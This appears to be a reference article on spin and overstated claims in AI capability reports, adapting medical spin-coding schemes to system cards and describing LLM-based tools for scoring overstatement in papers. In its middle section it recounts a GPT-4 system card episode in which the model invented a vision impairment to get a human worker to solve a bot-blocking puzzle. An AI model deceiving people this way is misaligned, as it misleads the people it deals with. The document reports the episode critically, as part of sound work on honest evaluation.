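# Spin and overstated claims in frontier AI capability reports

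## What spin is and what AI capability reports contain

Companies and academic researchers test artificial intelligence (AI) models and publish capability reports on what the models can and cannot do. Customers use these reports to choose products, and governments and developers use them to judge whether a model is dangerous. Claims in the reports can go beyond what the tests show. Suppose a developer gives a new model 200 multiple-choice questions in biology and the model answers 164 correctly, a score of 82%. The developer then writes in the report's summary that the model "reasons about biology at the level of an expert." The score is accurate, but nobody gave the questions to any experts for comparison, and choosing the right answer from four options is a small part of what a biologist does. Someone who reads only the summary would believe something the test did not show.

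Medical researchers call this spin, and they have been measuring it in clinical trials since 2010.

### What counts as spin

The usual definition of spin comes from Boutron and colleagues (2010), in *Reporting and interpretation of randomized controlled trials with statistically nonsignificant results*. They examined trials in which the treatment showed no statistically significant benefit on the main outcome, meaning that any apparent benefit could plausibly be due to chance. They defined spin as the use of "specific reporting strategies", whatever the motive, to present such a treatment as beneficial or to distract readers from the nonsignificant result. Of 72 such trial reports, 42 had spin in the conclusions of the abstract.

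That wording suits a trial with one main outcome and one significance test. AI developers usually report many tests at once and seldom name a main one in advance, so a broader definition fits their reports better. *Misrepresentation and distortion of research in biomedical literature* (Boutron and Ravaud, 2018) describes spin as reporting that fails to reflect "the nature and range of findings" and could affect the impression readers form, a way of distorting science "without actually lying". Applied to AI, spin is reporting that makes results look more favourable than they are, whatever the motive and even if every number is true.

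A high score is favourable on a coding test, but a low score is favourable on a test of whether a model could help someone build a weapon. Spin can therefore involve overstatement or understatement. An overstatement is a claim stronger or broader than its evidence. An understatement is a claim that rates an ability lower than the evidence supports or treats a weak test as proof of inability.

Spin differs from both fraud and honest error. In fraud, the measurements themselves are false, as when Volkswagen manipulated the emissions testing of its diesel cars. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for reporting AI safety tests, cites that case as a warning to AI developers. Spin leaves the measurements unchanged but affects how they are selected and described. An honest error, such as a bug in a grading script, produces a wrong number with no built-in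 tendency to raise or lower the score, though developers probably look harder for bugs that lower it. Boutron and Ravaud observe that spin, by contrast, often favours the author's own interests.

Leaving results out is a borderline case of spin. Chiu, Grundy and Bero (2017), in *‘Spin’ in published biomedical literature*, a review of 35 studies, separate spin from dropping a planned outcome from the report. In spin as they define it, the awkward result is in the document but the summary leaves it out. In one sample of wound-care trials that they cite, 32 of 43 reports gave at least one nonsignificant outcome in the main text, but only 12 abstracts did. Boutron and Ravaud count both practices as spin. The narrower definition has a practical advantage because anyone can detect that kind of spin by comparing two parts of the same document, while finding a result that was never reported takes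 a study protocol or a leak.

It is harder to decide whether tone counts as spin. A company that calls its model "our most exciting yet" does not mislead anyone about a score, but Boutron and Ravaud list persuasive rhetoric as a type of spin, such as claims of "strong" evidence or "a clear answer". A workable rule is to ask whether the word changes what a reader would believe about the result, as "expert-level" does and "exciting" does not. People can still disagree about this, which is why more than one person independently judged each text in 27 of the 34 studies of published texts that Chiu and colleagues examined.

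None of this requires proof of what the authors intended. Boutron and Ravaud think it almost impossible to tell whether spin comes from a poor grasp of method, imitation of common practice, unconscious bias or a wish to mislead. Proof of intent is rare. Lawsuits over the drug Neurontin made internal company emails public, and Vedula and colleagues, in *Implementation of a publication strategy in the context of reporting biases* (2012), identified spin in publications from 8 of 12 trials. The emails recorded the decision to spin for only one of those eight trials, and the researchers inferred spin in the others from the texts.

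California's SB 53, a law on the largest AI models (text in AGORA's *California SB 53*, 2025), forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but exempts reasonable statements made in good faith. A court may therefore have to consider motive. Motive doesn't matter to someone who only wants to know what a model can do, because an overstatement misinforms them just as much when it is sincere.

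### The documents

Capability claims reach the public in five main kinds of document, and the amount of checking varies a good deal between them.

| Document | Who writes it | Who checks it before publication | What readers use it for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conference paper | University or company researchers | A few anonymous reviewers whom the conference recruits | Building on a method, citing a finding |
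| Preprint | The same researchers | Nobody, apart from light screening by the website that hosts it | The same, often months sooner |
| Launch post | The developer's own staff | The developer | Choosing a model, writing news stories |
| System card | The developer's testing and safety staff, sometimes with outside testers | The developer | Judging the safety of a new model, meeting legal duties |
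| Risk report | The developer's risk specialists, occasionally an outside evaluator | The developer's executives, sometimes an outside reviewer | Judging whether the danger from a company's models is acceptable |

Peer reviewers read a paper closely but rarely rerun its tests, so readers of even the most heavily checked of these documents must largely trust its authors. The launch post, the article in which a company announces a model, is the least formal and probably the most widely read. In the July 2024 essay *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?*, Chan, a researcher who works on AI testing, judged the specific benchmark figures in such posts "almost always correct" but the headline claims often misleading. One would expect roughly this pattern from spin rather than fraud.

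System cards, also called model cards or model reports, give a new model's test results and safety findings. McCaslin and colleagues note that they often look like scientific preprints but frequently omit basic details of method, and that the teams behind them work to tight commercial schedules. Developers began publishing these documents voluntarily, but SB 53 now requires any company that trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations to publish a transparency report by the time it releases the model. A company with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and how far outside evaluators were involved. A system card can satisfy both requirements. Neither requires outside evaluators to agree before the model is released.

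A risk report is a longer document arguing that a company's models pose a stated level of danger. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the AI company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risk, staff experts draft a report every three to six months, colleagues criticise it, and the chief executive and a designated officer approve it. The policy requires outside review in two cases. The first is when a report covers a model that can automate AI research, as Anthropic defines this, and is too heavily redacted for an outsider to assess its conclusions. The second is when Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, one of the bodies that oversee the company, requests a review.

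Anthropic has gone beyond this minimum. It published *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) alongside an internal review and an independent one by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR (2026) later reviewed part of the company's February 2026 report. METR also wrote its own *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI taking part. The research institute GovAI, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, welcomes Anthropic's risk reports as a gain in transparency but points out that they still rely largely on self-reporting.

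### The parts of a claim

A capability claim consists of a test, a way of running the model on it, a result and a conclusion. Any of these can introduce distortion.

The test is most often a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that lets people compare models. Small changes to a benchmark can change what its scores mean. To test its o3 model, OpenAI changed ProtocolQA, an existing benchmark on laboratory procedures, from multiple-choice to open-ended questions. A model that guesses blindly scores about 25% on four-option questions and close to zero on open-ended ones, so the same percentage means different things in the two versions. McCaslin and colleagues grant that such changes can improve a test, but point out that outsiders cannot follow them unless the developer documents them well.

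Elicitation covers the prompts, tools, attempts and computing effort that testers use to bring out a model's best performance. Chan gives an example from OpenAI's launch post for GPT-4o. On MMLU, a benchmark of about 16,000 multiple-choice questions, the model scored 88.7% when testers had it work through intermediate steps before answering, a technique called chain-of-thought prompting, and 87.2% without it. OpenAI listed the higher score beside competitors' scores that were obtained without the technique.

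Weak elicitation, by contrast, tends to understate what a model can do. In its log of policy changes, Anthropic (2026) records that in 2024 some of its danger tests lacked chain-of-thought prompting or best-of-N, in which testers let the model try several times and keep the best attempt. The company thought the risk of a substantial underestimate was low. Similarly, if testers run a model only with its refusals switched on, a low score may reflect the refusals rather than what the model could do if someone bypassed them.

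The next element is the result and its uncertainty. In the invented biology test, if the 200 questions are a random sample of those the developer might have asked, the standard error of the 82% score is √(0.82 × 0.18 / 200), or about 2.7 percentage points, and a 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 77% to 87%. A three-point lead over a rival on a test of this size is weak evidence that the model is better. The score also needs a clear point of comparison. McCaslin and colleagues criticize reports that place a model "above human average" without making clear how expert the humans were.

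Most readers start with the conclusion. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* (2025), a guide for policymakers, recommends asking what the developer claims, what the developer tested, and whether the two match. It distinguishes a criterion, which a test can measure directly, such as the share of a set of biology questions that a model gets right, from a construct, such as expert reasoning about biology, which can't be measured directly. The guide's example is GPQA, a respected benchmark of science questions that companies cite to support much wider claims about reasoning.

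Every useful claim goes beyond its test, since nobody cares about those 200 questions for their own sake. Jo and Wilson (2025) argue in *AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability* that even treating a score as evidence of capability presupposes some theory of what being capable at the task means. They ask evaluators to state that theory so that others can dispute it. On this view, the invented summary is at fault because it gives no reason to think its generalisation holds.

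Conclusions about danger usually refer to a threshold, the level of capability at which a developer has said it will add safeguards or hold back a model. SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they define and assess their thresholds. One of Anthropic's is the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use chemical or biological weapons with the potential for catastrophic damage. No benchmark measures that directly, so the company that runs the test and wants to release the model also has to decide what score would amount to "significant" help. Anthropic wrote in February 2026 that it had come to depend on assessments "more subjective than we would like" to rule out that a model had reached another threshold, for automated AI research.

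### Incentives in both directions

A developer benefits from looking capable to customers and investors, but also from looking less capable of dangerous things to regulators, because crossing a threshold brings burdensome requirements. In Anthropic's policy, reaching the threshold for automated AI research requires ambitious security projects and comprehensive logging of the company's own development work, and is one of the triggers for compulsory outside review. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026), a position paper in favour of better model cards, accepts that developers have reason to present their systems favourably and to disclose selectively.

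Chan's essay contains an OpenAI example of each kind. In the GPT-4o launch post, OpenAI used the comparison that favored the model. In an earlier trial of whether GPT-4 helps people plan a biological attack, it applied a statistical correction that made it harder to find an increased risk, and reported no significant effect. Both choices suited the company. However, two examples selected by one critic cannot establish a pattern, and a cautious statistician might have defended the correction.

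Some critics suspect a third motive for alarming claims, which is advertising, since a product that might end civilisation must be powerful. Olson (2026), in *AI’s White Collar Wipeout Is All Part of the Hype*, calls fear "the ultimate sales pitch" and cites past warnings of existential risk by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. According to Neowin's *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos*, Altman has since accused Anthropic, a competitor, of the same tactic in how it presented the hacking abilities of its Claude Mythos model. The linguist Emily Bender, in a BBC article quoted by Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026), sees a pattern of "unsubstantiated claims of power".

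The best example supporting this suspicion is a story from the GPT-4 system card. The model could not solve a visual puzzle meant to keep out bots, so it pretended to have a vision impairment to get a human worker to solve it. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) compared the story with the transcripts. The researchers had told the model to hire someone, supplied an account and a false name, dealt with the worker on the model's behalf and prompted it when it lost track of the task. The model did make up the impairment by itself. According to Quanta Magazine, the system card left out the prompts and the human help, which made the model look more resourceful than it had been.

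Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) counters the charge of cynicism by pointing out that people at the big AI companies work with unreleased models and regard the danger as real. They may well be sincere, but their sincerity does not affect whether the evidence supports a particular claim.

These hypotheses make different predictions. If developers mainly want to stay below their thresholds, system cards should understate dangerous abilities, through weak elicitation or by treating a low score as proof of inability. If developers benefit from causing alarm, the cards should overstate those abilities by leaving out the help the model received. A critic who can switch between the two hypotheses can explain any system card. But each might be true of different findings. One would look for overstatement in an anecdote about a model lying to a stranger, which makes news and obliges the developer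 to do very little, and for understatement in the results of a weapons test, where a high score could delay a release.

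## Medical spin categories and how they apply to AI reports

Medical researchers look for spin using a coding scheme, a list of categories they set before reading the documents. Some of these categories apply to AI reports almost unchanged, but others depend on features of clinical trials that AI tests lack.

### Spin in clinical trials

In their 2010 study, Boutron and colleagues drew the 72 failed trials from 616 trial reports published in December 2006. Each of the 72 had a clearly identified primary outcome, the measure researchers choose in advance to decide whether a treatment works, and showed no significant difference on it. Two readers appraised each article using a standard, pilot-tested form.

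Starting from failed trials made spin easier to code. If a treatment missed its target, a conclusion that presents it as a success conflicts with the result, so coders don't have to judge how strong a positive result is.

| Part of the report | Reports with spin, out of 72 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Title | 13 | 18% |
| Abstract, results | 27 | 38% |
| Abstract, conclusions | 42 | 58% |
| Main text, results | 21 | 29% |
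| Main text, discussion | 31 | 43% |
| Main text, conclusions | 36 | 50% |

Spin was more common in conclusions than in results, and more common in abstracts than in the matching sections of the main text. The figures are rough, since the 95% confidence interval for spin in abstract conclusions runs from 46% to 70%. Spin in the abstract matters most because many doctors read nothing else.

Chiu and colleagues describe authors who presented a nonsignificant result as an effect, or who left the failed outcome out of the abstract and discussed significant secondary outcomes instead. In several later reviews, the most common strategy was to conclude that two treatments were equally good after a trial designed to show that one was better. Boutron's team also graded the severity of spin in conclusions. Signs of a high level include expressing no uncertainty, not acknowledging the failed outcome,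 and recommending the treatment for clinical use. Across the reviews that used this grading, 141 of 474 abstracts reached the high level.

Later audits give similar figures. *Detecting Spin in Clinical Trials with Large Language Models* (Ajdovec, Robnik-Šikonja and Šuster, 2026) reports that manual audits have found spin in 47% to 71% of the abstracts of trials that failed to confirm their hypothesis, depending on the field. *Reporting of primary endpoint and associated spin in randomized myeloma trials* (Singstock, Abdul Khader and colleagues, 2026) examined 71 trials of treatments for myeloma, a blood cancer, that began enrolling patients in 2015 or later. It found spin in 14 of the 22 trials with a nonsignificant primary outcome, and also in 9 of the 46 that succeeded. The most common form was optimistic language, such as calling nonsignificant findings "encouraging" or describing a "trend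 toward improvement".

There is only weak evidence that companies spin their results more than universities do. Chiu and colleagues pooled seven reviews covering 1,110 studies and found spin 1.08 times as often in industry-funded work, with a confidence interval from 0.87 to 1.34, so the true rate could be anywhere from 13% lower to 34% higher than in other studies. Hamdan, Niewchas and colleagues (2025), in *Spin in the Titles and Abstracts*, found spin in 13 of 27 industry-funded allergy and immunology trials and 16 of 30 publicly funded ones. Some fields do show a gap, such as hip and knee replacement research, where *Spin reporting is common in pilot and feasibility trials* found spin in 22 of 23 industry-funded studies and 16 of 21 with not-for-profit funding.

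The myeloma trials show the opposite pattern and suggest a reason for the confusion. Spin appeared in 8 of 12 trials with nonprofit funding but only 14 of 54 with full or partial industry funding. However, 30 of the 37 trials funded by industry alone had met their primary outcome, compared with 5 of the 12 nonprofit ones, and authors have less need of spin when they have a success to report. When Singstock and colleagues adjusted for this and three other factors, funding was no longer significant, but meeting the primary outcome was. It was associated with about 85% lower odds of spin, although that estimate is very uncertain because there were only 25 cases of spin. Chiu and colleagues likewise found that a nonsignificant primary outcome was the only factor that several studies had linked to spin.

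In medicine, a disappointing result predicts spin better than the funding source does. If the same holds for AI, the results to check most carefully are those that disappointed the developer, such as a low coding score or a high score on a weapons test.

### Schemes for diagnostic tests and prediction models

Testing an AI model is more like testing a diagnostic tool than testing a drug. In a diagnostic accuracy study, researchers compare scan or blood test results with patients' true conditions, and the main finding is an accuracy figure, as on a benchmark. *Overinterpretation and misreporting of diagnostic accuracy studies* (Ochodo et al., 2013) adapted the idea of spin to these studies, looking for reporting that makes a test seem better than its results justify. It found such reporting in roughly three in ten studies, according to HealthDay's *Overinterpretation Common in Diagnostic Accuracy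 Studies*.

Chiu and colleagues quote an example involving a test for histoplasmosis, a fungal infection. The researchers concluded that the method "appears to be" useful and asked for additional studies in patients, but they called it an "objective test" in the abstract and left out the request.

Ochodo and colleagues separated actual overinterpretation from potential overinterpretation, which covers omissions that make a misreading likely. For example, 57% of the studies gave no confidence intervals for accuracy, and 43% were unclear about the test's intended role. A scheme that counts such omissions together with misstatements will flag nearly every study. Among the 53 imaging studies, 16 had actual overinterpretation and all 53 had the potential kind.

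Clinical prediction models, which estimate the probability that a patient has or will develop a disease, are closer still to AI, and many are machine-learning systems. Dhiman, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Overinterpretation of findings in machine learning prediction model studies in oncology*, reviewed 62 cancer studies from 2019. None had an available protocol, a plan written before the study, so the reviewers compared each paper's methods section with its results. The two were inconsistent in 15 papers, mostly because the results included analyses that the methods section had not described. In one paper, the researchers had planned four models but reported only the "most robust".

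The comparisons between models were worse. In 32 of the 36 studies that built more than one model, the researchers compared their models in the discussion section, but none had made this an aim of the study or calculated how many patients the comparison would need. In twelve studies, they claimed that machine learning had outperformed regression, an older statistical method. Dhiman and colleagues call many of these comparisons unfair because the researchers let the machine-learning model find complex patterns but used regression in its simplest form. Of all 62 studies, 32 included comparisons with previously published models. The researchers tested the older model on their own data in only one of these studies and took its score from the original paper in the rest. An AI developer does something similar when it copies a rival's published score into a launch post without checking that both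 models were tested under the same conditions.

The choice of metric can also mislead. Discrimination measures whether a model ranks sicker patients above healthier ones, and calibration measures whether its probabilities match what happens. Adding ten percentage points to every patient's estimated risk doesn't change the ranking, so the discrimination score stays the same. Discrimination appeared in 38 of the 62 abstracts and calibration in only three. An AI developer makes a comparable choice when it reports how often a model is right but not how often it is confidently wrong.

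Researchers also recommended models too early. *Systematic review finds "Spin" practices and poor reporting standards in studies* (2023) covered 152 machine-learning studies across medicine. Of the 21 abstracts that recommended a model for daily practice, 20 did so without external validation, which means testing the model on patients whose data was not used to build it.

*SPIN-PM* (Andaur Navarro, Damen and colleagues, 2024) presents a framework based on findings like these, with seven spin practices and 14 "facilitators". A spin practice is a mismatch that a reader can confirm inside the paper, such as calling a model "excellent" when the study was too small to show it. A facilitator is a gap in the reporting that forces readers to make assumptions. Earlier schemes had counted selective reporting as spin, but the panel reclassified it as a facilitator because prediction studies rarely have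 public protocols, without which nobody can prove what the researchers originally planned.

One of the seven practices involves understatement. Researchers dismiss an existing model because it performed badly on one group of patients, then offer their own as the replacement. Medical classifications of spin therefore already cover cases where playing down a result serves an author's interests.

### Eight categories adapted for AI

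The table below was adapted for this reference, and nobody has tested how consistently coders apply it. It draws on three groups that Ajdovec and colleagues take from earlier work (misleading reporting, inappropriate interpretation and inappropriate extrapolation) and on the schemes for diagnostic tests and prediction models. For *Spin in Published Reports of Tinnitus Randomized Controlled Trials*, researchers similarly merged criteria for drug trials with criteria for diagnostic reviews, tried them on five studies and dropped one item because they could not apply it objectively.

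| Category | Medical form | AI counterpart | Test for the coder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selective outcomes | The abstract gives a secondary outcome that improved and omits the primary outcome that did not | The launch post lists benchmarks where the model leads and omits similar ones where it trails | Add the omitted results for the same ability. Does the claim still hold? |
| Favourable subgroups | The authors claim a benefit because one group of patients improved | The developer presents the score on part of a benchmark as the score on the whole | Does the score for the full set appear beside the claim, with a reason for choosing the part? |
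| Unsuitable comparators | Researchers compare a flexible new model with the plainest version of an old one | The developer compares its best setup with a rival's older model or default settings | Did both models get the same questions, prompts, tools, attempts and computing effort? |
| No significant difference read as equivalence | The authors call two treatments equally good after a trial too small to tell | The developer reports "no added risk" or "on a par with experts" after a small test | Does the confidence interval exclude every difference large enough to matter? |
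| Claims beyond the population tested | The authors recommend a model for hospitals where nobody has tried it | The developer describes a score on exam questions as skill at a profession | Replace the broad term with the exact tasks tested. Does the claim become much weaker? |
| Omitted harms or failures | The authors report benefits and leave out complications | The developer describes a successful run and leaves out failed runs or human help | Does the claim come with the number of attempts, failures and human interventions? |
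| Causal language without a causal design | "X increases Y", from a study that only observed patients | The developer credits one training method for a change between two models that differ in many ways | Did the testers vary only the supposed cause? |
| Hedges that cannot be falsified | "A promising option", after a failed trial | "May show early signs of" an ability that nobody has defined | What result would have made the sentence false? |

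For each claim, the coder finds the evidence in the full document and applies the test. If the claim and the evidence conflict, the coder marks spin. If the document leaves out something the test needs, such as the number of attempts, the coder marks a facilitator. The coder separately records whether the claim overstates or understates the ability, since the same category can include both.

*Large Language Models for Supporting Clear Writing and Detecting Spin* (Windisch, 2026) suggests a quicker way to check for selective outcomes, by asking whether a reader can clearly recognise the primary result in the conclusion. The study looked at ten cancer trials that a language model misread as successes when it saw only the conclusion. Six of the conclusions did not mention the primary outcome. Two others were merely confusing, because they named the winning treatment without mentioning that it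 was the older one. A misleading first impression is therefore a reason for a coder to look closer, since it may come from clumsy writing rather than spin.

Partial reporting is easier to miss. Ajdovec and colleagues used pairs of planned and reported outcomes that a human annotator had labelled as matching or different. The annotator labelled "blood pressure" and "systolic BP" (the upper of the two readings) as different because the reported outcome was narrower than the planned one. A developer that promises to test "cyber capabilities" but reports only capture-the-flag puzzles, a type of hacking exercise, has narrowed its outcome in the same way.

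The medical evidence is strong for some of these categories. Chiu and colleagues cite a sample of 128 abstracts of non-randomised studies, 53% of which used causal language, and a review of ten trials of implanted defibrillators, nine of which did not discuss complications. In the equivalence category, the closest medical parallel to AI safety claims is in *Classification and prevalence of spin in abstracts of non-randomized studies* (Lazarus and colleagues, 2015). According to *Moderate to high levels of spin in studies*, its scheme counts as spin any claim that a treatment is safe when the safety results are nonsignificant and the study was too small to detect harm.

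Spin researchers can also mistake an inconclusive result for evidence of no relationship. *Evaluation of spin in abstracts of papers in psychiatry and psychology journals* (Jellison, Roberts and colleagues) reported "no relationship" between industry funding and spin. Only 12 of the 116 trials had industry funding, and the confidence interval for the odds ratio ran from 0.3 to 3.2, so the odds of spin could differ roughly threefold in either direction.

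Of the eight categories, hedging has the weakest basis in medical spin research. In Boutron's grading, expressing uncertainty lowers the level of spin, so a coder who counted every "may" as spin would penalise authors for being honest about uncertainty. The category should cover only hedges that no reported result supports. "The model may be better than its predecessor, since the intervals overlap" is a proper hedge because it gives the result that makes the claim uncertain.

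### Coding an invented summary

Suppose a developer releases a model called Heron, and the system card opens with this summary:

> Heron fixed 71% of the bugs in our software test, ahead of the leading rival at 64%. A new training method has made it more honest. Heron found and exploited a flaw in a web server. Heron gives novices no meaningful help with dangerous biology. It may be showing early signs of scientific creativity. It refused 96 of 100 harmful requests in English, and we did not test other languages.

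The coder checks each sentence against the body of the card. In the software test, Heron had five attempts at each bug, and the testers counted a bug as fixed if any attempt worked. The rival had one attempt. With one attempt, Heron fixed 52%, 12 points less than the rival. The coder labels the sentence an unsuitable comparator, since it inflates Heron's ability even though both percentages are true.

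The honesty claim is based on a score that rose from 80% for the previous model to 86% for Heron. Heron is also larger and was trained on newer data, so the developer cannot tell which change produced the improvement. The claim therefore uses causal language without a causal design. To support it, the developer would have to train two versions of the model that differ only in the method.

Heron exploited the web server in one of 30 runs, after a tester had told it which page to examine. The sentence is coded as "omitted failures" and overstates Heron's ability, whatever the developer's motive.

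The biology sentence plays down a result. The developer ran an uplift trial, an experiment comparing how well people do a task with and without the model. Nine of the 20 novices who used Heron completed the task, against five of the 20 who did not. The difference is 20 percentage points, with a standard error of √(0.45 × 0.55 / 20 + 0.25 × 0.75 / 20), or about 15 points. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −9 to +49 points, so the result is compatible with Heron slightly lowering the novices' success rate or nearly tripling it. To say "no meaningful help" is to mistake a nonsignificant difference for equivalence. It would be accurate to say that the trial was too small to show whether Heron helps.

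The card contains no test or definition of scientific creativity. No result could contradict "may be showing early signs", so the coder marks it as an unfalsifiable hedge. A second coder might reasonably disregard the sentence as advertising that no reader would rely on.

The sentence on refusals gets no code because it gives a count and states the limit of the test. A strict coder could object to the missing confidence interval, but the omission would be a facilitator of spin at most.

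### Where the analogy breaks down

Heron's card is invented, and it was easy to code because its body contained all the inconvenient evidence. Real AI reports disclose less of that evidence, and they also lack much of what medical coders rely on.

Researchers usually register a clinical trial before it has results, so a coder can look up which outcome they promised to report. Hamdan and colleagues checked all 66 trials they studied against the registry. AI developers rarely register a primary outcome. The best substitutes are a safety policy that names a threshold in advance and the list of benchmarks in the developer's previous system card. If a benchmark disappears from one card to the next, the coder has reason to ask why, but the omission doesn't prove spin, because developers also retire tests on which every model scores close to 100%.

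Registration mainly helps readers catch spin and may do little to stop authors from writing it. *Ninety‐Seven Percent of Trials Investigating Robotic Interventions in Physiotherapy Contained Abstract Spin* found similar amounts of spin in trials with and without a registered protocol. Registering AI tests therefore probably won't remove spin from launch posts by itself.

AI reports also have no agreed line between success and failure. Boutron and colleagues could select failed trials because medicine has a conventional significance threshold. Nobody can select "failed" system cards this way, since a card may contain dozens of results and no rule for combining them. Finding spin in 40% of system cards would therefore not show that AI developers are more honest than medical researchers, whose 58% figure comes only from trials with a disappointing main result. Tests against a danger threshold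 are closest to the medical case, if the developer set the passing score beforehand.

AI developers also have more freedom in choosing comparators. A drug trial has a control group that belongs to the same experiment, and the researchers must describe it. An AI developer can choose among many rival models, each with several settings, and may use scores that someone else produced months earlier. A coder can still apply the test for unsuitable comparators if the developer discloses the settings, but otherwise can mark at most a facilitator.

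An author's interest in the product is another possible source of spin. Medical studies have found a weak link between industry funding and spin, but they compared published papers, most of which had been peer reviewed regardless of who paid for them. They don't show how authors behave when a company publishes a launch post about its own product without such review. Academics also have interests that could lead to spin. Dhiman and colleagues suggest that labelling a study "machine learning" could itself be spin, because the label helps researchers publish and win funding.

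Four of the eight categories apply fairly well to AI reports despite these differences: unsuitable comparators, equivalence, omitted failures and causal language. For each, a coder can point to a fact in the document, such as a different number of attempts or a wide confidence interval. The coder must still use some judgment, for example about how large a difference in risk would matter. The selective outcomes category applies only partly, because a coder cannot know about tests that the developer ran but never reported.

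In AI reports, coders must use their judgment to identify favourable subgroups, claims beyond the population tested and unfalsifiable hedges. Without a plan written in advance, a coder cannot tell whether the developer chose a subset of questions before or after seeing the scores. "Population" is also vaguer in AI. A trial's patients have a known age range and diagnosis, but nobody has a list of all biology tasks from which to sample a benchmark, so two careful coders can disagree about whether 200 questions support a claim about "laboratory knowledge".

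Disagreement between coders is fairly common even in medicine, where spin is easier to code. The two coders in Hamdan's team had a Cohen's kappa of 0.67 for the presence of spin, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Coders of AI reports would probably agree less often, at least on the looser categories. Anyone who counts spin across many documents, by hand or with software, should publish the level of agreement for each category.

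A total score would hide the disagreements. Andaur Navarro and colleagues say their framework is not a scoring tool, and the same caution applies to the table here. A launch post with one unfair comparison in its headline may mislead more people than a system card with six empty hedges on page 90.

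## Measuring overstatement across machine-learning papers

Researchers can code a small set of documents by hand, such as one company's system cards, but there are far too many academic papers for that. *Counterfactual LLM-based Framework for Measuring Rhetorical Style* (Qiu, Chen and Li, 2025) reports that ICLR, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, received over 10,000 submissions for 2025 and close to 20,000 for 2026. To measure overstatement on that scale, researchers use language models to assess the papers, and then have to check how accurate those assessments are.

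### Scoring claims against a paper's own evidence

*RIGOURATE* (James, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) compared the claims in each paper's abstract and introduction with the evidence in the rest of the paper. It used 872 papers with public peer reviews, 659 from ICLR and 213 from NeurIPS, another large conference. The team kept only papers whose reviewers had all given the same overall score, to avoid cases where the experts disagreed. Eight language models then annotated the papers.

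The first step was to find the claims. Software split the abstract and introduction into sentences, and each model labeled each sentence as the paper's own finding or as background. A majority vote among the models identified 10,641 claims, about 12 per paper. The researchers checked 200 sentences by hand and agreed with more than 98% of the labels.

The models then searched the body of the paper for support for each claim. The software had numbered every sentence, and the models returned the numbers of the supporting sentences instead of copying the text, which made them less likely to invent evidence. Five of the eight models could read images, so they also judged the figures and tables. In a check of 100 claim-evidence pairs, over 91% of the labels were correct.

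Finally, each model gave the claim an overstatement score from 0 (well stated) to 1 (clearly overstated). It scored the claim once using only the paper and again with each peer review added, because an expert reviewer may have noticed a missing experiment that a language model would overlook. The reviews raised scores by only 0.028 on average. They tended to raise low scores and lower high ones, which James and colleagues interpret as better calibration. But when a first noisy rating is extreme, a second usually lands closer to the middle, so this pattern would probably appear even if the reviews were useless.

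The team also trained a smaller model to reproduce these scores and tried it on a paper about sentence embeddings, the lists of numbers that models use to represent text. They rewrote one of the paper's claims at several strengths without changing the evidence. A version beginning "We formally prove" scored 0.85, since the paper contained measurements but no proof. A version that used the phrase "Our observations suggest" and described the effect as "one of several dynamics" scored 0.1.

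To test the scores against human judgment, two evaluators with PhD-level expertise rated 30 claim-evidence sets on a five-point scale. Their agreement with the automated scores, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.62, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. That is respectable for such a loose judgment, but 30 sets are about 0.3% of the claims. The sample also spanned the full range of scores. Raters agree more easily on a mixture of very good and very bad claims than on middling ones, so agreement on typical claims may be lower.

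James and colleagues set no score above which a claim counts as overstated, so they do not report a share of overstated claims comparable to the 58% that Boutron's team found for failed clinical trials. Their sample would also be a poor basis for such a figure, because it consists of papers on which all reviewers agreed, and such papers are unusual.

The scores also depend entirely on what the paper contains. A claim based on a flawed experiment scores close to 0 if the paper describes the experiment accurately, and the models cannot detect an unfavourable result that the paper leaves out. *FABSCORE*, by Chen, Zhao and colleagues, addresses part of this problem for AI-generated papers by checking the reported numbers against the code. The scale also has no values below 0, so it does not distinguish understated claims from accurate ones.

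### Measuring how boldly authors write

Qiu and colleagues set out to measure how boldly authors describe their results, separately from how good the results are. *Measuring AI Hype — With AI*, an article from MIDAS, a University of Michigan institute, reports that Jingyi Qiu's first two attempts failed and the third worked.

Qiu first asked a language model to rate how far each abstract overstated its paper's findings on a ten-point scale. Nearly every paper got a two or a three. The model lacked the expertise to judge whether specific claims had support, and it had no criteria for distinguishing a three from a six. Qiu then had a model write versions of the same abstract, graded from very cautious to very promotional, to place the real abstract among them. The model wrote the extremes reliably, but its intermediate versions were indistinguishable from one extreme or the other.

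For the third attempt, Qiu asked the model to write as particular people. A language model can imitate a sleep-deprived PhD student or a famous researcher such as Geoffrey Hinton, whereas "promotional level five" is poorly defined for it. The team created 30 such personas. A model extracted the methods and results from each paper, and each persona wrote an abstract from them, within 15 words of the original's length. The 30 abstracts for each paper therefore described the same findings in different styles.

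A second model acted as judge. It saw two abstracts of the same paper and picked the one with the stronger claims, which is an easier task than giving a number. The researchers compared every pair of personas on 20 papers, 8,700 comparisons in all, and converted the outcomes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, a standard method for ranking competitors from head-to-head results. It assigns each writer a positive strength. If persona A has strength a and persona B has strength b, then

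P(the judge picks A over B) = a / (a + b)

A writer's score is the natural logarithm of their strength. The sleep-deprived student scored 0.98 and a "methods-obsessed" researcher scored −0.03, which correspond to strengths of about 2.65 and 0.97. The judge should therefore pick the student's abstract over the researcher's 73% of the time (2.65 / (2.65 + 0.97)).

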